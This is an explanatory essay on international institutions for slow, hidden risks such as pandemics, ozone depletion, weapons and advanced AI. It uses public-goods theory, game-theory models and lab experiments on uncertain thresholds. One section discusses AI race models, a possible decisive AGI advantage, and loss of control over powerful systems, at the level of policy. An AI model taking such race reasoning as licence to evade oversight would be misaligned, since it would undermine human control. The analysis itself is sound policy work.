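# International coordination on slow and hidden risks, including advanced technology: what joint institutions and investment can sustain

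## Why states struggle to act together on slow and hidden risks

A slow or hidden risk is a danger whose harm arrives late, or is hard to see until it arrives, so little public pressure builds beforehand. Examples include pandemics in the years between outbreaks, the thinning of the ozone layer, the spread of dangerous weapons, and the failure or misuse of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). No country can deal with these risks alone, and governments that want to act usually build a joint institution, which is a standing body, fund or treaty system that several states set up and pay for together. One example is the World Health Organization (WHO), the health agency of the United Nations.

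Disease offers a familiar contrast between a slow risk and a visible emergency. Between outbreaks, laboratories test samples, clinics report odd clusters of fever, and researchers work on vaccines for viruses that are making almost nobody ill. This work is dull, but an outbreak brings money and attention. Scientists identified the Bundibugyo virus, one of several that cause Ebola disease, in Uganda in 2007. There was still no approved vaccine when it spread through parts of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) and Uganda in 2026. Jimenez and Nsofor (2026), in *We Knew About the Bundibugyo Ebola Virus for 20 Years*, blamed a lack of investment, arguing that the virus was familiar and the technology existed. Theirs is an opinion piece, and money may not have been the only obstacle. By 6 October 2026, the DRC had counted 8,728 confirmed cases and 4,205 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola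 disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026).

Hidden risks are often hidden from the people with the money to address them. Mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox, had caused sporadic outbreaks in poor African communities for over 50 years before it became a global problem. WHO declared it an international emergency in 2022 and again in 2024, and it eventually affected 82 countries, according to a review by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, reported in *Declaring A Health Emergency Is A 'Signal Of Failure'* (Cullinan, 2026). After the 2022 declaration, wealthy countries rolled out vaccines while the DRC, the epicentre, had none. Signs of a new variant appeared there in 2023, but little happened until August 2024.

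Katrín Jakobsdóttir, a former prime minister of Iceland, told a Berlin conference in October 2026 that the measure of success in prevention is a crisis that never happened. *The Crisis That Didn't Happen* (Hossain, 2026), which reported her remark, also gave estimates that a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 has about a 2% chance of starting in any given year and that preventing such diseases at their source would cost about $20 billion a year. At those odds, a government that spends nothing on prevention during a five-year term has roughly a 90% chance that no such pandemic will start before the term ends. Even a recent catastrophe seems to motivate governments only briefly. Barely three years after COVID-19 ended, many world leaders showed little interest in preparing for the next pandemic, according to *As Global Pandemic Approach Flounders, Experts Offer Blueprint To Protect All Citizens*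 (Cullinan, 2026).

States also do not give risks attention in proportion to their size. Once the chance that an asteroid will strike the Earth passes 1%, governments mobilise a coordinated international response. No comparable arrangement exists for a collapse of the Atlantic Ocean current system that helps keep Europe warm, although *A system under stress*, by Mineur, Möller-Loswick and Olin-Pape, describes this as a far higher risk with equally catastrophic consequences. Coordinating on an asteroid is probably easier because it has a date and a trajectory.

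### Public goods and free riding

Even a government that took the long view would have a reason to hold back, because most protection against slow risks is a public good, which means that people can enjoy it whether or not they paid for it, and one person's use leaves no less for others. A lighthouse guides every passing ship, including those whose owners gave nothing towards it. Similarly, a global public good benefits every country, including those that contributed nothing. Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) gives the examples of deflecting asteroids, eradicating polio, keeping international time and limiting climate change. These goods differ in who has to supply them, but all invite free riding, which means enjoying a public good while leaving others to pay for it.

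A hypothetical example shows why countries are tempted to let others pay. Suppose ten equal countries each decide whether to spend $1 billion a year on watching for new diseases, and every billion spent prevents $3 billion of expected damage, spread evenly over all ten. If all ten pay, each avoids $3 billion of damage, for a net gain of $2 billion. If only nine pay, the country that abstains gains $2.7 billion at no cost. Because each country gets back only $0.3 billion from its own $1 billion, it is $0.7 billion better off not paying, whatever the others do. If all ten reason this way, none pays and each loses the $2 billion it could have gained.

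*Why Cooperate?* (Anomaly, 2009), a review of Barrett's book of the same name, argues that global public goods often give each country's leaders an incentive to make choices that leave all countries worse off. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A national government can solve this problem within its borders by taxing everyone, but there is no world government to do the same. The effects are clearest where international rules are weakest. *Why Is International Cooperation Required* (LibreTexts) gives the example of fishing on the high seas, where each party has a strong incentive to take what it wants.

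Slow risks give states even less reason to spend on prevention. The money comes out of this year's budget, but the damage it prevents may be decades away, when other politicians are in office. That damage is also uncertain, so a finance minister can always hope it never comes.

In disease surveillance, free riding may not be the main obstacle to cooperation. Welsh, in *International Cooperation Failures in the Face of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, points out that poor countries receive outbreak warnings without paying as much for them as rich countries do. This is technically free riding, but a warning is worth little to a country that lacks the clinics and drugs to act on it. Its failure to pay also does not undo what the rich countries have bought, whereas one country's rising carbon emissions can cancel another's cuts. Welsh sees who bears the burden as the bigger difficulty. When states revised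 the International Health Regulations, WHO's binding rules on outbreaks, in 2005, they required every country to build its own capacity to detect and respond to disease but created no mechanism to help poor countries pay for it. Apart from free riding, a government may also keep quiet about an outbreak because it fears losing money if other countries respond by restricting trade and travel.

### Agreements that nobody can enforce

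In principle, countries that suffer from a danger could strike a bargain with the countries that cause it and pay them to stop. *After Hegemony* (1984), by the political scientist Robert Keohane, takes up an analogous argument by the economist Ronald Coase about a paint factory whose soot dirties the washing at a neighbouring laundry. The laundry could move its drying indoors for $20,000, or the factory could stop the soot for $10,000. Even if the law lets the factory pollute, the laundry can offer it, say, $15,000 to clean up, and both come out ahead without a judge's order.

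Coase's result, however, holds only if a legal framework settles who is liable for what, everybody has perfect information, and bargaining costs nothing. World politics meets none of these conditions. Governments conceal what they are doing, negotiations among many states are slow and expensive, and no court can reliably make a state pay. Keohane turned the argument around and argued that states build institutions largely to make up for these missing conditions.

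Under a long-standing custom, which the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties wrote down, states must carry out in good faith the treaties they have joined. This legal duty gives them a reason to keep their word, but it does not guarantee enforcement. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* shows how much that can matter, using a model in which each of two countries promises to match the other's emission cuts at a rate it has chosen. Both countries cut more if the promises hold, but if both are free to go back on them, the only stable outcome is the level of emissions they started with.

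No authority above states can compel them to keep an agreement, so it has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member prefers to keep it. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* describes one way this can happen, borrowed from the theory of environmental treaties. Members of a coalition step up their own efforts when a country joins, which rewards the newcomer, and scale back when a country leaves, which punishes it. The coalition is stable when no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

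Members who scale back their own efforts to punish a country for leaving also hurt themselves. When the risk is slow, the country that left may not feel the effects for years. A penalty from another field, such as lost trade, can help because it hurts at once. The ozone layer takes decades to heal, but the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects it, succeeded partly because its members threatened to restrict trade with countries that stayed out, as *Earth stewardship* notes.

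### What a joint institution does, and what "sustain" means

A joint institution can take on four jobs, and many combine several of them.

- **Establishing facts.** The International Asteroid Warning Network, part of a system that Rhodes and Kemp (2024), in *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, rate fairly highly for detection and early warning, brings together astronomers' data on objects that might hit the Earth.
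- **Pooling money.** The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, awarded $499.6 million to 20 projects in February 2026, as Hossain reported.
- **Sharing access.** Under a planned annex to WHO's Pandemic Agreement, countries would share samples of dangerous pathogens and receive a fair share of the resulting vaccines and treatments, though negotiators had yet to finish the text when the Independent Panel issued its appeal, *The events of 2026 show why the world cannot wait* (2026).
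- **Checking promises.** The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons sends inspectors to verify that states are keeping the treaty that bans those weapons.

Saying that states have *sustained* such an institution can mean that it still exists, that it still has money, or that it still reduces the risk. People easily confuse these meanings, which causes a good deal of disagreement about whether international bodies "last".

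The two major weapons bans of the late twentieth century were both in force, but had very unequal resources. In a survey first published in 2019, Rhodes and Kemp put the chemical weapons organisation at around 500 staff with a budget of about €70 million a year. The treaty against biological weapons had a support unit of three people, too few to find out whether anyone was cheating, and no system of inspection, because negotiations to create one had failed in the early 2000s. Rhodes and Kemp still judged the norm against both kinds of weapon to be strong, so the biological weapons treaty may have achieved something despite its lack of resources.

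States' continued membership in an institution is poor evidence that it reduces risk. Before 2005, states routinely broke the core provisions of the International Health Regulations, and Welsh observes that they did so without bothering to withdraw. Mineur and colleagues see the same pattern from the UN Security Council to environmental treaties, where gridlock, weak enforcement and chronic underfunding limit what existing institutions can do.

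Whether an institution still reduces the risk is also the hardest of the three to establish. A severe Ebola outbreak followed within months of the Pandemic Fund's awards. Few projects could have changed much by then, so the outbreak does not show that the fund is useless, and a quiet year would not have shown that it works. Budgets and membership lists are much easier to count, and it is always tempting to judge an institution by them instead.

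### Two expectations about what lasts

Scholars of international relations disagree about how much joint institutions matter. Institutionalists, of whom Keohane is the best known, expect cooperation to last when states deal with one another repeatedly and share information, without assuming goodwill. Keohane distinguishes cooperation from harmony, in which each state's selfish policies happen to suit the others. States cooperate when their interests partly conflict and they adjust their policies anyway.

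On this account, institutions give members a common standard for judging one another's conduct and regular meetings at which to do so. They also save governments from negotiating everything afresh. Most importantly, they link separate decisions. Under the post-war trade rules, a discriminatory tariff became a breach of shared rules rather than a dispute between two countries, so it could justify retaliation and damage the offender's reputation in later deals. This turns a one-off prisoner's dilemma into a repeated one, in which members can punish cheating later. They still have to do this themselves, and Keohane concedes that such enforcement is "neither swift nor certain".

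Keohane predicts from this that international institutions are "easier to maintain than they are to create". Founding one may take a dominant power or a sudden crisis. Once it is running, its members benefit from the information and contacts it provides, and they know how hard it would be to build a replacement. His evidence was that the main trade and monetary organisations had outlived the period of American dominance in which they began.

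Realists expect cooperation to last as long as it suits the strongest states. In *The False Promise of International Institutions*, Mearsheimer (1994) argues that states have no authority above them, can harm one another, cannot be certain what others intend, and want to survive. They therefore compete for security and watch whether a rival is gaining more from a deal than they are. He accepts that states often cooperate, but argues that the institutions they use reflect the distribution of power and the calculations of the great powers, and have "no independent effect on state behavior". On this view, an institution could not hold its members to the old bargain if those calculations changed.

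Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, answered that this misstates their claim. They too expect cooperation only where states share significant interests, and they hold that institutions matter "in conjunction with power realities". They also pointed to Mearsheimer's 1990 suggestion that, without a Soviet threat, NATO, the Western military alliance, might disintegrate and the European Community would probably grow weaker. Five years later neither was in decline. The European Community, by then the European Union, had just admitted Austria, Finland and Sweden, and NATO was studying how to enlarge, though it had not yet added any members. The criticism is fair, but two European bodies over five years make a small sample, and their record shows only that they still existed and that states wanted to join. Realists can accept that an institution may survive for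 decades, provided that it does not make powerful states do anything they would otherwise have refused to do. Better evidence would come from cases in which a powerful member's interests shifted and the institution still changed what that member did.

Slow risks are a harder test for institutionalist theory than the trade and monetary bodies on which Keohane built it. Trading partners deal with one another constantly, and a new tariff is obvious to the exporters who pay it. If a country lets its disease laboratories run down, the other members may see nothing to react to for years, so they have fewer occasions to reward or punish it. Keohane and Martin would reply that institutions are good at providing information, in security as much as in trade, but for a hidden danger that depends on whether members give the institution access.

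## Working out what kind of cooperation the risk needs

Before governments design a joint institution, they need to know whose behaviour decides the outcome, because that largely determines who has to join, who has to pay, and whether anyone needs to enforce the deal. One rich country could perhaps deflect an asteroid for everyone, but a single country that lets a disease circulate can spoil an eradication campaign that every other country has finished. The economist Scott Barrett uses this distinction to classify global public goods in *Why Cooperate?*.

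### Five kinds of public good

The table condenses Barrett's scheme, which AI Impacts (2016), a research group that studies the future of AI, reproduces in full.

| Type | What supply depends on | Example | Is shared funding needed? | Is enforcement hard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best shot | The single best effort, by one country or a group | Asteroid defence | Yes, if a group supplies it | Not normally |
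| Weakest link | The country that does least | Disease eradication | Sometimes | Yes, unless coordination is enough |
| Aggregate effort | The total of what all countries do | Cutting emissions | Yes, with rich countries helping poor ones | Yes |
| Mutual restraint | Countries not doing something | Not testing nuclear weapons | No | Yes |
| Common standards | Countries doing the same thing | Measuring time | No | No, once enough countries join |

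A best-shot good is likely to be provided if one country's own benefit exceeds the whole cost. Polio vaccines met this condition. An American charity, the March of Dimes, paid for research on both main vaccines because polio was an American problem, and the whole world then used them. If no single country gains enough but the combined benefit still exceeds the cost, several can pool their money, as European states did to build the CERN physics laboratory. Diseases that rich countries do not have get too little research. Barrett's chapter in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) cites an estimate that in 2000 only 10% of the world's health research money went to the 90% of the disease burden that affects the poorest people.

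Self-interest gets countries to start contributing to aggregate-effort goods, but then it stops being enough. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that if the United States alone followed the Montreal Protocol's limits on ozone-destroying chemicals, it would gain 65 times what it spent. But the world would still lose 10.3% of its ozone by 2050, compared with 15.7% if nobody acted and 1.9% if all the treaty's members did. Problems of the same type can still differ in difficulty. Anomaly's review of Barrett points out that ozone-destroying chemicals had fairly cheap substitutes and fossil fuels did not, which probably partly explains why the ozone treaty succeeded and the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases failed.

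Mutual restraint, in which each state holds back from something it could do, needs no fund, but each state may gain by breaking its word. With common standards, each party gains by complying, which is why pilots and air traffic controllers want a shared language whether or not anyone makes them use it.

Negotiators can sometimes turn a hard type of cooperation into an easier one. From the 1920s, governments tried to limit how much oily water tankers could flush into the sea, but nobody could monitor the discharges. In the 1970s a new convention, MARPOL, instead required tankers to carry ballast water in separate tanks, which inspectors in port can check. As more ports turned away ships without these tanks, more owners had a reason to comply, and by 2003 the convention's members accounted for almost 97% of the world's tonnage.

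Few real dangers fit a type exactly. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, argue that strict weakest-link and best-shot goods are uncommon and that milder versions are more useful. With a "weaker-link" good, such as protecting networked computers from viruses, the smallest effort matters most, but extra effort elsewhere still helps. With a "better-shot" good, the largest effort matters most, but the next largest still helps, as the second polio vaccine did. They also classify promoting nuclear non-proliferation as better-shot, whereas Barrett classifies it as mutual restraint. Both classifications are defensible, because one powerful state can do a lot to discourage others from building bombs, but the result still depends on those others holding back. It is therefore safer to classify particular tasks than whole dangers.

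### Smallpox, where the weakest link held

In 1967, when WHO began an intensified campaign against smallpox, the disease was still killing between 1.5 and 2 million people a year. A country eliminates a disease by vaccinating enough people that each case leads, on average, to fewer than one new case. If one case would infect R₀ others in a population without immunity, the share of people who must be immune is 1 − 1/R₀. For polio, R₀ is about 6, so about 83% must be immune. The disease can survive if even one country falls short, so eradication depends on the country with the lowest vaccination rate.

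The smallpox eradication campaign cost about $298 million from 1967 to 1979, or about $23 million a year. Countries where smallpox still circulated paid about $200 million and international aid covered $98 million, according to *Lessons and Benefits*, a chapter of WHO's official history. Smallpox had been costing the world about $1.35 billion a year. Developing countries bore more than $1 billion of that, mostly in the lost economic output of people who died, which the historians extrapolated from Indian data. Rich countries spent the other $350 million or so, largely to keep the disease from returning. The United States, the largest donor, saves as much as its total contribution every 26 days.

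Barrett's chapter for the task force gives a benefit-cost ratio of 459 to 1 for smallpox eradication. This compares the present value of the savings, $45 billion, with the international contribution alone. Adding the $200 million that affected countries spent lowers the ratio to about 150 to 1, although they would have spent some of that on controlling smallpox anyway. In another paper Barrett put the ratio at about 90 to 1.

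Both Cold War rivals, the Soviet Union and the United States, helped eradicate smallpox. A Soviet delegate proposed global eradication in 1958, and the Soviet Union later sent very large quantities of vaccine to Asia and some to Africa. *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, another chapter of the official history, records that the United States provided almost all the outside help for western and central Africa. While smallpox survived anywhere, travellers could bring it back, so industrialised countries had to keep vaccinating. Eradication would free both powers from that expense without giving either a military advantage. Foreign policy probably played a part, since American leaders could present disease eradication as both generous and useful in the contest with Moscow.

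Even so, the campaign nearly ran out of money. The first vote on its budget passed by two votes, and cash donations totalled less than $200,000 a year during its first seven years. In February 1976, when the only known cases were in Ethiopia, the programme's director wrote that he could not fund the work there beyond April or May. The compulsory part of WHO's budget supplied $34 million, about a third of the international total. Barrett (2007) notes in *The Smallpox Eradication Game* that, in theory, this financing should not have been vulnerable to free riding because donors stood to gain so much. He suspects that governments did not understand how much they would gain.

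Smallpox was also an easy case in that once every other country had eliminated it, the last one had a strong reason to follow, since it could then stop vaccinating too. Some poor countries lacked the means, not the incentive. Barrett, in *Global Disease Eradication*, uses a formal model to show that this incentive will not exist for every disease. The last country counts only its own benefit, and its neighbours' vaccinations already give it some protection, so it may prefer to live with a few cases. Eradication then needs enforcement, however much the world would benefit.

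Eradication has changed the kind of cooperation smallpox needs. As countries stopped vaccinating, they became more vulnerable to a deliberate release of the virus. Keeping the world free of smallpox now depends partly on mutual restraint.

### Repeated play and hidden cheating

Game theory puts numbers on Keohane's argument that repeated dealings discourage cheating. Suppose two states have a deal, and in each period a state receives one of three payoffs:

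- T, the temptation payoff, if it cheats while the other cooperates;
- R, the reward, if both cooperate;
- P, the punishment, if both cheat.

T is larger than R, and R is larger than P. Each state multiplies the value of the next period by a weight d, between 0 and 1, which is low if it is impatient or doubts that the relationship will last. If either cheats, the other stops cooperating for good. A cheat therefore gains T − R once and then loses R − P in every later period. Cooperation holds if

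d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, d must be at least 0.5. This means a state will keep its promise if it cares at least half as much about next year as about this one, a standard most governments could meet.

Now suppose that cheating stays hidden for m periods. The cheat collects T for all of them before the punishment begins, and the condition becomes

d^m ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

If the other side needs five years to notice cheating, d must be at least 0.87, because 0.87 to the power of five is about 0.5. At ten years, d must be at least about 0.93. The yearly temptation to cheat and the punishment are the same as before, but the punishment now comes so late that it deters only a patient government. This is a serious problem for slow and hidden risks, whether the cheating is a neglected disease laboratory or a secret weapons programme. Faster verification, meaning checks that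 states are doing what they promised, can save a deal without a harsher penalty.

The model optimistically assumes that the victim will recognise cheating when it comes to light, and will punish it even though doing so also hurts the victim. This is plausible with two states, but the threat of punishment becomes less credible with many, which limits how many members an agreement can have.

### Why a long future makes states bargain harder

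Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, regards agreeing on the terms of a deal as easier than getting states to keep it, because the winners can compensate the losers if cooperation produces an overall gain. He criticises the negotiators of the Kyoto Protocol for working on targets and timetables instead of participation and enforcement.

The political scientist James Fearon showed that the two halves are harder to separate. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), he argues that a long future makes a deal easier to enforce but, for the same reason, gives states more reason to fight over its terms. Suppose a government could secure an extra $1 billion a year by holding out for better terms. If d is 0.5, that income is worth $2 billion in total. If d is 0.95, it is worth $20 billion, and the government can justify a much longer deadlock.

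Cooperation that relies on repeated dealings needs patient governments, but these governments may also negotiate for years. They may stall because they expect a deal to last, so a stalled negotiation does not show that the parties see no value in one. Letting members revise the terms after a few years should lower the stakes of the first round, but it also makes them less certain about what they are joining.

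### Relative gains

The calculations so far assume that a state cares only about its own payoff. In Mearsheimer's realist account, states also care about relative gains, meaning what they gain compared with a rival, because a lead can become military power.

To see how much this matters with the same numbers, suppose a state puts weight r on its lead over the other side and 1 − r on its own payoff, and gets 0 if it cooperates while the other cheats. Joint cooperation produces no lead, so it loses value as r rises. Cheating on a cooperator keeps its full value of 5, because the cheater also leads by 5. When r is 0.5, the d needed for cooperation rises from 0.5 to about 0.78, and to 0.95 if cheating stays hidden for five years. When r is 1, the state cares only about its lead, and cooperation fails for any d below 1.

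Few states care only about their lead, even over an enemy. Washington and Moscow could cooperate on smallpox because neither had much reason to fear a rival that no longer needed to vaccinate. Duncan Snidal, in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991), found that concern about relative gains obstructs cooperation much less once more than two states matter, because a state that refuses a deal with one rival may fall behind the others. Cooperation is therefore hardest when two dominant powers are working on a technology with military uses.

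### Technology races

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a race of this sort in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI system. Each has a capability level and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing. Enmity measures how much a team minds a rival winning safely, from 0, where it does not mind, to 1, where a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

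When there are two teams and each knows the other's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between them, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.4, safety rises to 0.5 and the chance of disaster drops to 50%. More teams can also make the race more dangerous, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. Surprisingly, the danger also grows when teams know more about one another's capabilities and their own.

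Openness may make a race more dangerous, but Emery-Xu, Park and Trager found in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023) that information can also reduce risk. Intuitively, the effect depends on what the information reveals. Two rivals who learn that they are level have more reason to cut corners, while a leader who learns that it is far ahead has room to slow down. Leaders and laggards also have different incentives, which Stafford, Trager and Dafoe include in their model of two unequal states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022). A state that has fallen far behind may see recklessness as its only chance of winning, so a wide gap does not guarantee caution on both sides.

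These models explain how sensible governments could end up taking risks that none of them wants, but they are poorly suited to predicting how large those risks will be. Armstrong and his co-authors assume one race with one winner, in which safety work always slows a team down and the teams cannot sign an agreement. In practice, some safety work makes a product more useful, and states can negotiate while they compete.

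### Does a decisive prize remove the future?

The threat of retaliation can sustain cooperation only if states will have later chances to retaliate. A blog post, *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), argues that a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task, may not offer those chances. Overfishing shrinks the catch, so cheating gains less and less, and everybody can see the damage. A lead in AI, by contrast, may grow with time and stay hidden, and whoever reaches AGI first might be able to end the competition for good. A state that expects to do so need not fear retaliation.

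The logic is sound, but it needs strong assumptions. One is that the race consists of a single round. A contest that may end at any moment still has a future, though a less certain one, so cooperation remains possible but slow detection does more damage. Suppose a government would normally give next year a weight of 0.95, but sees a 10% chance each year that the contest will end for reasons unrelated to its own conduct. The weight falls to about 0.86. In the earlier example, that is easily enough to sustain cooperation if cheating is detected after one year, but just too little if detection takes five.

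The argument is stronger if cheating itself can win the prize. With the same payoffs and d at 0.9, permanent cooperation is worth 30. If a secret dash would bring a prize worth 50, a state that expects to succeed will cheat, and no later punishment can deter it. Cheating becomes worth less than cooperating if the dash carries more than a 40% chance of a disaster that leaves the state with nothing. The same is true if rivals have a better-than-even chance of discovering the dash and stopping it, after which both sides go back to competing, a future worth 10. The post makes a version of the first point when it concedes that the prize may be illusory if racing makes a state more likely to lose control of what it builds.

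Governments' beliefs matter more here than the facts. A state may race for a prize that does not exist, or hold back because it overestimates the danger. The superpowers reached partial agreements on nuclear weapons, even though these also seemed to offer an enormous advantage to whoever moved first. But each could retaliate after an attack, their tests were detectable, and they had decades to negotiate. A decisive AI prize would weaken all three conditions, so restraint would depend much more on detecting a state's rush for the prize before it succeeds.

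### Dividing up the risk from AI

"AI risk" covers several tasks that need different kinds of cooperation. In 2016, AI Impacts applied Barrett's types to some of them, assuming that governments rather than companies would lead development. Three tasks matter most for joint institutions.

**Safety research** is mainly a best-shot good. If one group finds a reliable way to keep a powerful system under control and publishes it, developers everywhere can use it. "Better-shot" is probably more accurate, since a second team working independently may catch the first one's mistakes. A small group of capable countries could pay for this work without waiting for everyone else. AI Impacts expected governments to make a serious attempt at it if they were not racing one another. The result is a public good only if they share it, and a developer in a race may keep a method secret if it also improves performance.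 Getting developers to use a published method is a separate problem.

**Safeguards on widely available models** are closer to a weakest-link good. Once a developer lets people download a model, nobody can reliably recall the copies, and someone planning an attack can choose the capable model with the weakest protections. This calls for minimum standards in every country able to produce such models, with help for those that lack the expertise to apply them. More countries will be able to produce them if models of a given capability become cheaper to build. Here too the milder form fits better, because strong safeguards in most places still stop people who use whatever model is easiest to get. An agreement that leaves out a few countries can therefore reduce some of the risk.

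**Restraint at the frontier** is the hardest part. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. States might agree not to build certain systems, or not to build them until they have passed agreed tests. Each state would be tempted to break such an agreement, as in the repeated game, and military rivals would also care strongly about relative gains. AI Impacts hoped that a taboo could help, like the one against using nuclear weapons, which no state has used in war since 1945. But a limit on training AI would be closer to a ban on developing a weapon, which is much harder to check than a ban on using one. A state could break the limit inside an ordinary-looking data centre, whereas a nuclear attack is impossible to miss.

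Progress on one of these tasks can make another harder. In the example of the secret dash, a 40% chance of disaster was just enough to make the dash worth no more than cooperation. If shared safety research cut that chance to 10%, the dash would be worth 45, against 30 for cooperation. The race would be less dangerous, but states would have more reason to join it. Governments that pool their safety research may therefore need to negotiate restraint at the same time, while fear of disaster still supports it.

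## Agreeing on a danger before it has done visible harm

Fear of disaster can support an agreement only if governments share the fear, and a warning alone seldom makes them share it. In January 2005 experts called the weak levees of California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb". Californians approved $4.1 billion for flood control in 2006, after Hurricane Katrina had flooded New Orleans. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) uses the case to illustrate a pattern found in American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004.

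### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra compared federal disaster spending in about 3,100 US counties with votes for the president's party. Spending on relief, mostly payments to people who had lost crops or property, won votes. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person gained the party about 0.77 percentage points in a county, or roughly one vote for every $27,000. Spending on preparedness, such as flood protection and earthquake planning, had no detectable effect on votes.

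Healy and Malhotra also estimated that a 1% increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the following cycle by about 0.105%, or $49.4 million of an average $47 billion. The increase cost $6.7 million, so each dollar prevented about $7.37 of damage in a single cycle. Over the life of the investment the figure is about $15, assuming 4% annual interest and defences that lose 6% of their value each year. This is an average, and they accept that the next project would probably save less. Even $5 would be a good return, but federal spending on preparedness fell relative to spending on relief, from 28 cents per dollar before the 1988 election to 5 cents before the 2004 election.

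It is less clear why voters behave this way. Impatience doesn't seem to explain it, because relief paid in the final year before an election won about as many votes as relief spread over three years. Perhaps few people noticed the preparedness money, which never exceeded $3.55 a head in the run-up to an election. *Preparation versus relief* (2021), a news article from Washington University in St Louis, describes a later study by Bechtel and Mannino that supports this explanation. They found that opposition to preparedness spending came from missing or mistaken information about its advantages rather than a lack of personal experience of disasters.

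The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, which summarises a 2022 paper by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, goes further and argues that legislators underestimate public support for preparedness. This is compatible with the election results, because people can favour flood defences when a researcher asks and still vote on other issues.

Disasters focus attention only briefly. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing the flood defences among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% called flood protection their top concern. The two questions differed, so the real fall was probably smaller, but Healy and Malhotra reasonably conclude that even Hurricane Katrina raised interest only temporarily.

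Spending on a joint institution wins even fewer votes than spending on a levee, because much of the money goes to laboratories or inspectors abroad and foreigners share the benefit. A government that wants to pay anyway needs some assurance that others will too, and that assurance depends heavily on how precisely all the governments know where the danger lies.

### How precise a warning has to be

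Some slow risks have a threshold beyond which gradual change turns into large and sudden harm. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested what happens when people know that a threshold exists but not exactly where it is. They divided 500 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany into groups of ten.

Each student had €11 to spend and another €20 that could cover losses. They could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, with the chips representing cuts in emissions. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but each member lost €15 if the group's total fell short of the threshold. The players first announced a target for the group and a non-binding pledge of their own, then decided once how much to contribute.

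In one version the threshold was exactly 150 chips. In the other four, a computer drew it at random from a range centred on 150 after everyone had contributed. Reaching 150 takes 15 chips from each player, which cost €6 and return €7.50, so each player ends with €32.50. If nobody contributes, each ends with €16.

Game theory predicts that cooperation should collapse once the range is too wide. Suppose the group has bought enough chips to be safe wherever the threshold falls. A player who holds back one expensive chip saves €1 but gives up its €0.05 return, a net gain of €0.95. The chance of catastrophe then rises by 1/w, where w is the width of the range in chips, and this costs the player 15/w euros on average. Holding back does not pay as long as

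15/w ≥ 1 − 0.05, which means w ≤ 15/(1 − 0.05) ≈ 15.8.

If the threshold lies between 145 and 155 (w = 10), holding back a chip costs a player €1.50 in expected losses, which is more than it saves. Widening the range to between 140 and 160 (w = 20) lowers that cost to €0.75, so a selfish player holds back. This turns a coordination problem into a prisoner's dilemma, because the group would still gain from the chip, which costs €1, returns €0.50 and cuts the ten players' expected losses by €7.50.

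The students behaved much as the theory predicted.

| Threshold (chips) | Width of range | Groups certain to be safe | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145–155 version each had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the catastrophe. Every group in the 140–160 version suffered it. Pledges were easy to make in all five versions, but far fewer players kept them once the range was wide enough that they could gain by holding back.

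Earlier work by the same pair suggests that uncertainty about the severity of the catastrophe does not have this effect, but the size of the loss does matter in the formula. If each player stood to lose €30, cooperation could survive a range of about 31.6 chips. Convincing governments that a disaster would be worse than they thought could therefore offset some uncertainty about when it would strike.

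Scientists often learn more about a threshold as it gets closer, so a warning may arrive after years of uncertainty. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, simulated this in a game with 240 volunteers from the University of Western Australia. Groups of six played ten rounds. Each player started with $40, could contribute $0, $2 or $4 a round, and lost 90% of the remainder if the group's total contributions fell short of the threshold. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The rest knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, and in round six some of these groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

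A wide warning, which put the threshold between $84 and $156, did not help. Groups that received it had an average 38% chance of safety, compared with 42% for groups with no warning. Groups given a narrow warning, between $108 and $132, averaged 61%, still well below the 90% among groups that knew the threshold from the start. The narrow warning clearly increased contributions in the second half of the game, but its effect on safety was not statistically significant. With only ten groups in each version, chance may explain some of the difference. The groups given the narrow warning had also contributed somewhat more than the unwarned groups before the warning came.

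Only two of the ten groups reached an average of $22 each, which would have guaranteed safety. Most of the others seemed content to aim for about $20 each, which left a 50% chance of disaster. Hurlstone and colleagues conclude that early warnings can prompt action, but that other mechanisms may be needed to get groups to full safety.

### From students to states

These experiments are good evidence about incentives. The groups faced the same prices and the same average threshold, so uncertainty about the threshold almost certainly caused the collapse in cooperation. The exact figures mean little outside the laboratory, because the dividing line of 15.8 chips depends on prices the experimenters chose, and nobody can work out its equivalent for an ice sheet or an AI system.

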